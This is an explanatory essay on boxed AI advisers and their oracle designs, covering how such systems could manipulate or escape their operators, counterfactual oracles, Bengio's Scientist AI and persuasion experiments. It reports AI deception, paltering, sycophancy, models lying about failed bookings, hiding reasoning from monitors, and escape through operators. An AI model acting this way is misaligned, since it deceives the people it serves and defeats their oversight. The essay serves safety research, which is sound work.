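# Manipulation by Advanced AI Advisers and the Case for Low-Bandwidth Communication

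## What a boxed AI adviser is and why its words are a risk

A boxed AI adviser is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions. It has no network connection and controls no machinery. A few people, its operators, type questions, read the answers and decide what to do about them. Suppose the operators work for a drug company and ask which of forty compounds to take into trials. The adviser names one and gives a page of reasons, and the company spends two years and a great deal of money on that compound. The adviser influenced the company only by producing text that people read and believed.

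In AI safety, *boxing* means making an AI safer by restricting its connections to the world rather than by changing its goals. An *oracle* is a boxed AI that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, traces the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An *adviser* is any AI system that affects the world only through what people do after reading its answers. Since the early 1990s, researchers have disagreed about whether people can safely use such a system when they have no good reason to trust it. One proposal is to severely limit how much it can say.

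### Why people propose the arrangement

Much of what people hope to get from a very capable AI is information, such as a diagnosis, a proof or a better battery design. An AI that only provides information and lets people decide how to act on it seems to offer most of the benefit with much less risk.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also pointed out in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013) that a box closes off physical routes of escape, of which an AI with access to a factory would have many. Crude barriers work better than clever ones, because a superintelligent system might hack an elaborate electronic lock, but without limbs it cannot get through a wall.

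Armstrong also thought that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an AI that acts on its own, but would all accept the same short description of a safe oracle: it stays in its box and answers accurately. He used the length of the description as a rough guide to the difficulty of the task, and concluded that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than a safe oracle. He warned against taking this estimate literally, and it calls for further caution because an accurate answer can still mislead.

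### The reader as the means of acting

A box that let nothing out would be safe, but the AI would be useless unless someone could look at its output. Once someone does, the output affects the world through what that person does next. Operators can sign contracts, run code, build a device from a blueprint or plug in a network cable. The adviser can therefore do indirectly anything its operators can do, if it can get them to do it.

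The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this objection early. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data line to masters who think a million times more slowly. Half a minute outside the house would be about a year inside it. Vinge thought that, given years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. They would need speed and patience but no superhuman insight. Vinge separately objected to building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, and competition would favour the unrestricted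 one. The same objection could be raised against limits on what an adviser may say.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. It reviews ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that one might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. The paper distinguishes capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivational control, which shapes its goals. Armstrong's shorter 2013 paper makes the same distinction. Confining the AI and denying it a body are forms of capability control. Motivational control tries to give the system goals that would lead it to stay in the box and answer truthfully even if it had other options. Armstrong also included checks to catch bad behaviour early. For example, operators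 might pick some of the oracle's answers at random, after it has given them, and work out those questions for themselves.

Limits on output are a form of capability control. Armstrong suggested restricting an oracle to three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that social engineering (talking people into breaking their own security rules) would take it considerably longer. He acknowledged that every further question gives the oracle another chance to pass a hidden message, and that even a terse answer can influence human affairs through its content. He expected more from research on motivation than from further work on boxes, which he believed people already understood fairly well. But motivational control protects the operators only if they have got the AI's goals right, and they may have no way to tell. Limits on output are appealing mainly because they don't depend on knowing those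 goals.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, carried the idea further with designs that include the low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a short list fixed in advance. They assumed that the box itself is perfect. Even then, an oracle could feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail its operators, or give answers whose remote effects lead to its release. At the time, they had little evidence of how easily people give way, beyond informal role-plays in which a person playing the AI sometimes persuaded a human gatekeeper to let it out. They therefore made the worst-case assumption that at least one of the answers an oracle could give would eventually free it, and that the oracle would find that answer.

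These papers focus on escape, but an adviser can do harm without leaving its box. It could stay boxed for years and still decide, through its answers, which drugs a company develops.

### Persuasion, manipulation and true answers

Good advice also changes minds, so manipulation has to be distinguished by how it influences people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses *persuasion* as the general term for influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to think them over, so it succeeds only if the evidence stands up to scrutiny. *Manipulation* is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately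 creating a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion is separate because it forcibly narrows a person's options. Blackmail, which is on Armstrong and O'Rourke's list, is therefore strictly coercion, though it would also reach the operators as text.

Because the definition concerns the process, Akbulut and colleagues accept that manipulation harms people as reasoners even when it fails or happens to leave them better off. It also harms them through its outcome if it changes their minds in a way that goes against their interests. Even if the compound turns out to be a good drug, the adviser could have manipulated the company into choosing it. A run of good results therefore gives the operators of a boxed adviser only weak evidence that it is dealing honestly with them.

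An answer can also mislead when everything in it is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked American participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot. For some participants, the researchers told the chatbot to argue that the theory was true. A fact-checking system rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In these conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with its ordinary safeguards, raised belief in the theory by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a further experiment, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its checkable claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the gain in belief fell to 4.55 points.

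Part of that large drop occurred because, in about 15% of the conversations under the accuracy instruction, the model did not argue for the theory at all and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues call the technique *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. The model emphasized suggestive facts, left out context, and placed true claims side by side so that the reader would draw a false conclusion. The participants were members of the public with no special reason to distrust the chatbot, and wary operators might do better. But a paltering answer would give those operators fewer clues than a lie would, because it contains no false statement for a fact-checker to flag. In the drug company's case, the page of reasons could list five real strengths of the compound and omit the one animal study that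 showed liver damage.

Armstrong's hope that everyone could agree on a short description of a safe oracle may be hard to fulfil. "Answers accurately" would have to cover what the oracle leaves out as well as what it says, and people with different values disagree about what counts as a fair selection of facts.

### Counting what an adviser can say

A *bit* is the information in one choice between two possible messages. Each further bit doubles the number of possible messages, so *n* bits distinguish 2^*n* of them. *Bandwidth* is how many different messages the adviser can send, measured in bits per answer or per period of time. This measure lets us compare very different forms of answer.

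| Form of answer | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | about 1.6 |
| One item from a list of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Five facts picked from 1,000 true ones | about 8 trillion | about 43 |
| 50 words drawn freely from a 20,000-word vocabulary | about 10^215 | about 700 |

The last figure comes from treating every word as a free choice. One word chosen from 20,000 carries about 14.3 bits, because 2^14.3 is roughly 20,000, so fifty words carry about 714 bits. Real sentences carry much less, since grammar and sense rule out most strings of words. But even a tenth of that figure would allow 2^70 possible messages, more than a billion trillion, in a paragraph that takes fifteen seconds to read.

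The row about facts shows why requiring truthfulness and limiting bandwidth are different safeguards. An adviser that may mention any five of a thousand relevant truths can shape the impression it leaves without stating a falsehood, because it has 43 bits of choice in which five to mention.

Bits add up across answers. Ten yes-or-no replies have 1,024 possible combinations, as many as a single choice from the longer list, so a limit per answer does little unless the operators also limit the number of questions. The number of bits also doesn't measure the stakes of an answer, since a "yes" is one bit whether the question is about lunch or about launching a missile.

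### The argument for low bandwidth

An adviser can steer its operators against their interests only if it can send a message that would have that effect, and the more messages it can choose from, the more likely it is that one would work on them. Free text allows far too many messages for anyone to inspect beforehand, but operators could review a list of 1,024 answers in about 17 hours, at a minute each, and remove any that looked dangerous. The restricted advice can still be very useful, because operators can benefit greatly from knowing the right choice on a well-made list, even without the reasons for it. A tight limit on bandwidth should therefore reduce the adviser's power to manipulate more than it reduces the usefulness of its advice.

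The case for low-bandwidth communication can fail in two ways. A one-word answer may steer people as effectively as an essay if they simply do what it says. Giving people a list without any reasons may also leave them with advice that they cannot check and so should not follow.

### Why the question is live in December 2026

For most of its history, this debate was about machines that nobody had built. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. They say many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are reportedly far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff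 are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some question whether to train new ones at all.

One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Sources also described internal models that hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring it, which would remove one way for operators to check an answer. Mills's report rests largely on unnamed sources and gives no details of the tests. At least one of the incidents it mentions, a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, was a break-in rather than persuasion, so the report does not establish how much of the trouble comes from models influencing the people who read their output.

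A model used only inside a company may still write code and run experiments on the company's computers, so it is not yet boxed. But only the company's staff read its output, and they are better placed than almost anyone to give the model more access. Some people see a solution in keeping the most capable systems inside the companies and giving outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company is also responsible for how it uses its own models.

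## Why an adviser might steer its readers, and whether that motive can be removed

The risk that an adviser will manipulate its operators depends partly on what it could gain by steering them. It might have a goal that it could pursue better if it were no longer confined. Its developers might have trained it on people's approval, which rewarded pleasing answers over correct ones. Or they might have rewarded it for accurate predictions, which can give it a reason to steer readers when its predictions affect the events they describe. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

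### A goal beyond answering

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that some answer would free the oracle, and they model its choice as a single decision. The oracle chooses one output from the set {*o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*}. Outputs *o*₁ to *o*ₙ each end the episode with an ordinary reward, while *e* leads to the oracle's release, after which it receives the highest reward possible. An oracle that maximises reward therefore chooses *e*, even if it has no hostility towards people. The same oracle would answer honestly if no other output earned a higher reward than an honest answer.

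Release would be very valuable to an oracle because, outside its box, it could take over the machinery that issues its rewards or stop anyone from switching it off. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work which holds that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal. On that view, a capable system that pursues goals will tend to seek both.

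The model also assumes that *e* always works, but the argument doesn't depend on this. Suppose the adviser gets a reward of 1 for an honest answer, 100 for release and 0 for a failed attempt. An attempt then has a higher expected reward than an honest answer whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If the operators subtract 100 for each failed attempt, the chance must be above about 50%, but they can only penalize the attempts they notice.

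A system can acquire such a goal without anyone intending it. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and worked together towards goals that nobody had specified. The incidents are good evidence that present training can produce unintended goals, but much weaker evidence that a boxed adviser would pursue one through its answers, because those agents could run code and use tools.

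### Training on people's approval

Developers usually finish training a language model by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often prefer to hear that they are right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In their idealised account, training turns the original model π_base into a new one:

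π(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

Here *x* is the user's message, *y* a possible answer, *r* its reward and β the strength of the training. *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose that before training a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, and that the reward, based on people's preferences, is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. Agreement rises to about 40% with β = 1 and about 83% with β = 3. If the model had agreed only once in a thousand answers, agreement would reach about 2% with β = 3, so a model that is already sure of the facts is fairly well protected.

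Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tested. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from rising. But developers can measure whether it has risen only if they know which of the users' beliefs are false, and they may not know this when the adviser knows more than they do.

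OpenAI ran into the problem in a public product. Its update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The model became markedly sycophantic, and the company withdrew the update. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have made the model sycophantic in combination. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

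Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how much worse than flattery the results of training on user feedback could get. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, and had other language models play users who rated conversations thumbs up or thumbs down. They retrained the model on those ratings and repeated the process. The conversations started from 128,000 opening situations. Some users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Others tried to book a ticket through a tool that then failed, asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics.

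Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became steadily more extreme. The therapist encouraged drug use, theft and violence when users hoped it would. The booking assistant learned to hide booking errors and say it had bought the ticket, because users couldn't see the error and tended to give lower ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The closest parallel to a boxed adviser is the case where users asked whether to try something harmful, because the model could affect what happened only through what they did next. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers had arranged for these users to enjoy the harmful act and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, which they call unrealistic.

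The therapist model was also trained on a mixed population of users, only some of whom would reward harmful advice. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful advice only to them.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the retrained models often scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies, but the model learned instead to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

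When Williams and colleagues gave one of the retrained models a private scratchpad, its notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often included an explicit plan to manipulate the user for the user's own benefit. An operator could learn something from reading such notes, but the researchers warn that the notes may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

These users were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The evidence from real people is less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than human respondents did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic answers also made people trust the model and rely on it more, and these effects could build up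 over repeated use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave Anthropic's Claude. Users tended to rate conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them favourably, at least in the short term. A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore reward the model for such conversations.

A boxed adviser has only a few regular operators, which may make manipulation easier. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on the average rater. An adviser that has answered the same five people for a year has a good deal of information about each of them.

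### When accuracy rewards influence

Developers could reward an adviser for answers that turn out to be right instead of answers that people like. If it predicts a company's profit, for example, they can wait for the accounts and compare. That takes flattery out of the reward. But when a prediction can affect its own outcome, the adviser can also score well by pushing the world towards what it predicted. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who is also trying to forecast the results. The player can forecast accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

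Armstrong and O'Rourke use an example with companies whose investors and customers react to published forecasts. If *u* is the profit a company would have made had nobody seen a forecast, and *p* is the forecast, the actual profit is

actual profit = 0.7*u* + 0.6*p*

Suppose a company's undisturbed profit, meaning its profit if no forecast is published, is 6. A published forecast of 6 produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong because people read it. An accurate forecast must equal the profit it produces, so *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore forecast 10.5, and the company would make 10.5, which is 75% more than its undisturbed profit.

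The oracle can arrive at this forecast without planning anything. Suppose its developers simply retrain it each year to match the previous year's result:

| Year | Published forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 7.80 |
| 2 | 7.80 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| Eventually | 10.50 | 10.50 |

The error shrinks every year. From the developers' side, this looks like a forecasting system that is getting better at its job.

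The company example has only one self-confirming forecast, but in other cases the oracle has a choice. Suppose an oracle publishes the probability *p* that a bank will fail, and nervous depositors react so strongly that the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. A forecast of 50% is honest, because the true probability is then also 50%, but its expected squared error is 0.25. If the oracle announces that failure is certain, the true probability becomes 90% and the expected error falls to 0.1. Announcing that failure is impossible gives the same error. So the oracle scores best by exaggerating, and its reward is the same whether it ruins the bank or saves it. An oracle with even a slight preference between those outcomes could act on it without lowering its score.

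*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies this gap between the forecast that scores best and the forecast that is true once published. It develops scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that make the gap arbitrarily small. Under these rules, the oracle in the bank example would report close to 50%. But in the company example, the forecast that is true once published is 10.5, so honesty in this sense still allows a great deal of influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. One predictor's gain is then always the other's loss, so a more predictable world, which helps both equally, gives neither an advantage.

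### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke instead propose rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer, a design they call the *counterfactual oracle*.

1. The operators ask about some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next quarter. The oracle produces an answer *o*.
2. A random process decides whether an *erasure event*, *E*, takes place. The operators might set its probability at 1%.
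3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero. Only then do the operators read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of *F* to arrive from a source chosen in advance, and pays the oracle according to how close it came.

In symbols, the reward is

*R* = *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and *S* is the score for accuracy. The oracle has to commit itself to an answer without knowing whether there will be an erasure. If people read the answer, the reward is already fixed at zero, so neither a persuasive message nor a self-fulfilling forecast can raise it. Even the releasing output *e* earns nothing. The only answers that earn anything are those that score well in a world where no one has seen them.

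The score has to make the honest estimate the best one. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of the quantity. The simplest is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². Its expected value during an erasure splits into two parts:

−Var(*F* | *E*) − (𝔼[*F* | *E*] − *o*)²

Var is the variance, which measures how unpredictable *F* is, and 𝔼 is the expected value. Since nobody reads *o* during an erasure, the oracle can't change the variance. It can only reduce the second term, which it brings to zero by answering *o* = 𝔼[*F* | *E*]. For example, if a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the answer 6 has an expected squared error of 4, while the answer 8 has one of 8.

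Any strictly convex function *g*, meaning one whose graph curves upwards, gives a proper scoring rule *S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). This score is the height at *F* of the straight line that touches the curve at *o*. The line lies below the curve everywhere else, so the expected score is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Choosing *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives *F*² − (*F* − *o*)², which is the squared-error rule with *F*² added.

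The extra *F*² makes no difference to the oracle's best answer when the oracle has no influence over *F*, but it makes a large difference when people read the forecast. For the company whose undisturbed profit is 6, this second rule gives a reward of 8.4*o* + 0.2*o*², which keeps rising as the forecast rises, so the oracle would do best by naming the largest number it could write. A rule that rewards honesty when the forecast is hidden can therefore reward wild exaggeration when it is published, and the counterfactual design depends heavily on keeping the scored answer hidden.

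Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with 26 fictional companies, whose undisturbed profits run from 25 down to 0. A very small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, learns to forecast the profit of whichever company the operators name. It gets feedback only from erasures, and its error in those cases falls to zero. When people read the forecast, the error stays well above zero, because the formula makes the actual profit 1.3 times the undisturbed one. For a company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the network forecasts 6 and the company makes 7.8.

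This experiment is a toy illustration, since the network can't persuade anyone and nothing in its set-up resembles release. It confirms that a system trained only on unread forecasts learns to predict the undisturbed profit instead of drifting to 10.5. It doesn't show whether a system able to reason about its operators would acquire the intended motive from the same reward.

### Where the counterfactual design falls short

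The oracle can only learn to answer questions that an automatic system can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. After an erasure, someone who hasn't seen the answer must test the treatment, or there is nothing to score. For a drug company with forty compounds, that could mean paying for the trial of a compound it would never have picked. Requests for a strategy, a design or an explanation are harder to score, because no instrument can measure the right answer later. The scoring system must also be one that the oracle can't manipulate, or the oracle could earn its reward without answering correctly.

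The answers also describe a world in which nobody read them. Sometimes the operators want this, as when they need to know how bad a flood would be without a warning to decide whether to issue one. However, an investor who plans to publish the forecast needs 7.8 or 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle gives 6.

Erasure can fail to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts when there are several oracles. If an erasure hides the first oracle's answer and impatient operators put the same question to a second, the first oracle's reward depends on a world in which people have read the second's forecast. If both forecast 10.5, publishing the second forecast drives the profit up to 10.5, and the hidden first forecast earns a perfect score. This can happen even though each oracle on its own meets the specification. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that operators must not repeat a question after an erasure.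 Such a rule would be hard to enforce in a large organisation or between competitors with similar systems.

The most serious doubt is whether training produces the intended motive. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that maximises exactly the reward they define. In practice, developers use a reward to adjust a network, and the network may end up with a different aim that earned the same reward during training. A leftover preference about the outside world would be especially troublesome here. If erasures happen 1% of the time, accuracy matters to the oracle in one case out of a hundred, and it can influence readers in the other ninety-nine. A preference for influencing them could therefore outweigh the accuracy motive with only about a hundredth of its strength. More frequent erasures would help, but the operators would lose an answer each time.

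### A predictor without a stake in the outcome

Bengio proposes building a system that never acquires preferences about the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the plan and calls the system *Scientist AI*. The paper describes an agent as having intelligence, means of acting in the world, and goals. Scientist AI's designers would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two as far as they can. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. The Predictor is supposed to have no freedom in choosing its answer, since only one number is the best estimate.

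In a July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues give a formal safety argument for this plan. Part of it concerns the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, which is full of people pursuing goals, and they may pick up those goals. Before training the Predictor, the designers would rewrite most text as a record of who said what. "This product is safe" would become "the company said on this date that the product is safe", and the Predictor would estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

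Another part is *consequence-invariant* training, in which developers score the Predictor only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data. They never adjust it, or choose between versions of it, because of what happened after people used its answers. This training never creates a link between influence and reward, so the operators can read every answer. The counterfactual oracle design breaks that link by hiding some of the answers from them.

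The two designs would also treat the company example differently. The counterfactual oracle would forecast 6. The Predictor, adapted to forecast an amount, could forecast the result of publishing any given figure, such as 7.8 if the operators publish 6 and 10.5 if they publish 10.5. Separate code then searches for a forecast that would stay true once published. If there are several, the code chooses among them by written criteria, such as the lowest risk of harm. Predictions can still be self-fulfilling, but the choice among them is made by code that people can inspect rather than by the network.

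A guardrail then uses the Predictor's estimates to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. If the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that its answer would lead to serious harm, the system withholds the answer.

Such a guardrail is only as honest as the Predictor. The main theorem in the 2026 paper therefore limits the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

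probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

*R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of performance on the training objective, counting all possible Predictors before any training. *C*_bad is the most that training could multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

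The argument for a small *R*_shell is that the harms in question would require many wrong answers, all erring in the same direction. If a harmful plan needed thirty safety checks to fail, and each failed independently half the time, all thirty would fail about once in a billion tries. But a neural network's errors are often not independent. A single learned disposition, such as a hidden goal, could cause all thirty failures at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that such dispositions are also rare, and that consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal that would favour them. This is a reasonable argument for a small *C*_bad, but the theorem assumes a limit on *C*_bad rather than proving it. The assumption is also hard to check, since they concede that outside testing could hardly certify that training was consequence-invariant.

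One of their own examples shows a further limit of their formal definition of consequence-invariance. A point moves left or right along a line, and published predictions influence its direction. A Predictor that meets the definition can't steer the point towards a chosen spot on one side, but it could still keep pulling the point back to the centre, because that behaviour looks the same when left and right are swapped.

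The 2026 results consist of theorems and arguments and do not include a trained system. The paper states what rewriting the data must achieve but does not give a finished procedure for doing it. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, systems that act on the Predictor's estimates, or interactions among several Predictors. Such interactions were also a weakness of the counterfactual oracle. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

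### From doubtful motives to a narrower channel

Operators can learn little about an adviser's motives from its good behaviour under observation, because a model can treat 98% of its users well and manipulate the rest. The counterfactual oracle and Scientist AI are both meant to have better motives, but whether they do depends on what training produced inside the network, which operators can't inspect.

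The low-bandwidth oracle's short list doesn't rely on that promise. It protects the operators by leaving out *e*, but they may fail to recognise *e* when they write the list.

People can use both kinds of protection together. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI as one layer in a larger system and suggests supplementing the Predictor's own assessments with partly independent controls. A narrow channel could be one of these controls, and the Predictor already comes close to having one, since a probability rounded to the nearest per cent has 101 possible values, or less than seven bits. The design can also return an explanation in ordinary language, which helps people check the estimate but would give a Predictor that had acquired a hidden goal far more room to persuade them.

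An adviser's motives matter even under the tightest limit on communication, because the adviser still chooses which of the permitted answers to give. If an operator asks whether a plan is sound and the wording shows that they favour it, the adviser can flatter them with a single "yes".

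## How well AI persuades in conversation, and what shorter messages change

An AI adviser with a motive to steer people is dangerous only if it can do so well. Researchers can measure this skill without determining the model's goals, by instructing it to change people's minds on a subject and recording how far their opinions move. Kobi Hackenburg, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, led two large studies of this kind. In the later one, the researchers also made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, a first step towards testing low-bandwidth communication.

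### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, adults from an online survey panel rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

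Some of the human persuaders were a random sample of ordinary people, and others had advanced through a four-round online persuasion tournament. The debaters had competed at world championships and practised on real participants beforehand. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The experts also competed for cash prizes, including bonuses of £1,000.

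The AI moved opinions further than any of the four human groups. Its lead was 8.2 percentage points over random laypeople, 5.6 over the tournament winners, 4.6 over the debaters and 5.9 over the canvassers. In the first experiment alone, its lead over the debaters was 6.0 points. Averaged over the first two experiments, a conversation with the AI shifted attitudes by 13.9 points compared with the control group, and no individual human persuader did better.

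The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may tell us little about real donations. That is a fair point about the size of the effect, but the result still extends the AI's advantage from stated opinions to giving away a small amount of money.

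### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap in two ways. They gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They also tested a restricted AI whose replies were about as long and as slow as the debaters' own. The restriction sharply cut the AI's *throughput*, which is how much text a persuader produces per message and per minute.

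| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before replying | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | (baseline) |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |

Coaching the debaters narrowed the AI's lead but left most of it. Restricting the AI cut its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to 0.0, allowing for rounding.

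The models were poor at keeping to a length. When the researchers told them to write about 51 words, some regularly ran over and others fell short. So each day the researchers set a new target, ℓ_t, for each model:

ℓ_t = (*E* − *p*_t · *M*_t) / (1 − *p*_t)

Here *E* is the average length they wanted, *p*_t the share of conversations completed, and *M*_t the model's average length so far. Suppose *E* is 51 words and a model has averaged 61 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6, or about 44 words. This works for an experiment, which needs only the right average. Operators who distrust their adviser would need software outside the model to cut off every answer at the limit.

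The researchers cut the words in each reply by 81%, but the AI's persuasive effect fell by only about 30%. If we take 13.9 points as the unrestricted effect, the restricted AI still moved people by about 9.7 points. One reason may be that it made more factual claims per word. The number of claims fell to a third while the words in each reply fell to less than a fifth, so if the conversations had about the same number of turns, the restricted AI made about 70% more claims per hundred words.

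### Why the number of claims seems to matter

These claims are ones that a fact-checker could look up, such as a figure for hospital waiting times. An automated system picked them out of the persuaders' messages and checked them by web search. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The fit was equally good among the human groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

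Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account. Restricting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. Among the human persuaders, those who said they relied mainly on stories, values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who said they relied on facts.

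The group's earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had already linked persuasion to information. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling them simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, while telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60. Two established techniques, moral reframing (putting a case in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (relying on sympathetic listening and personal experience), did worse than the simple instruction to persuade. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

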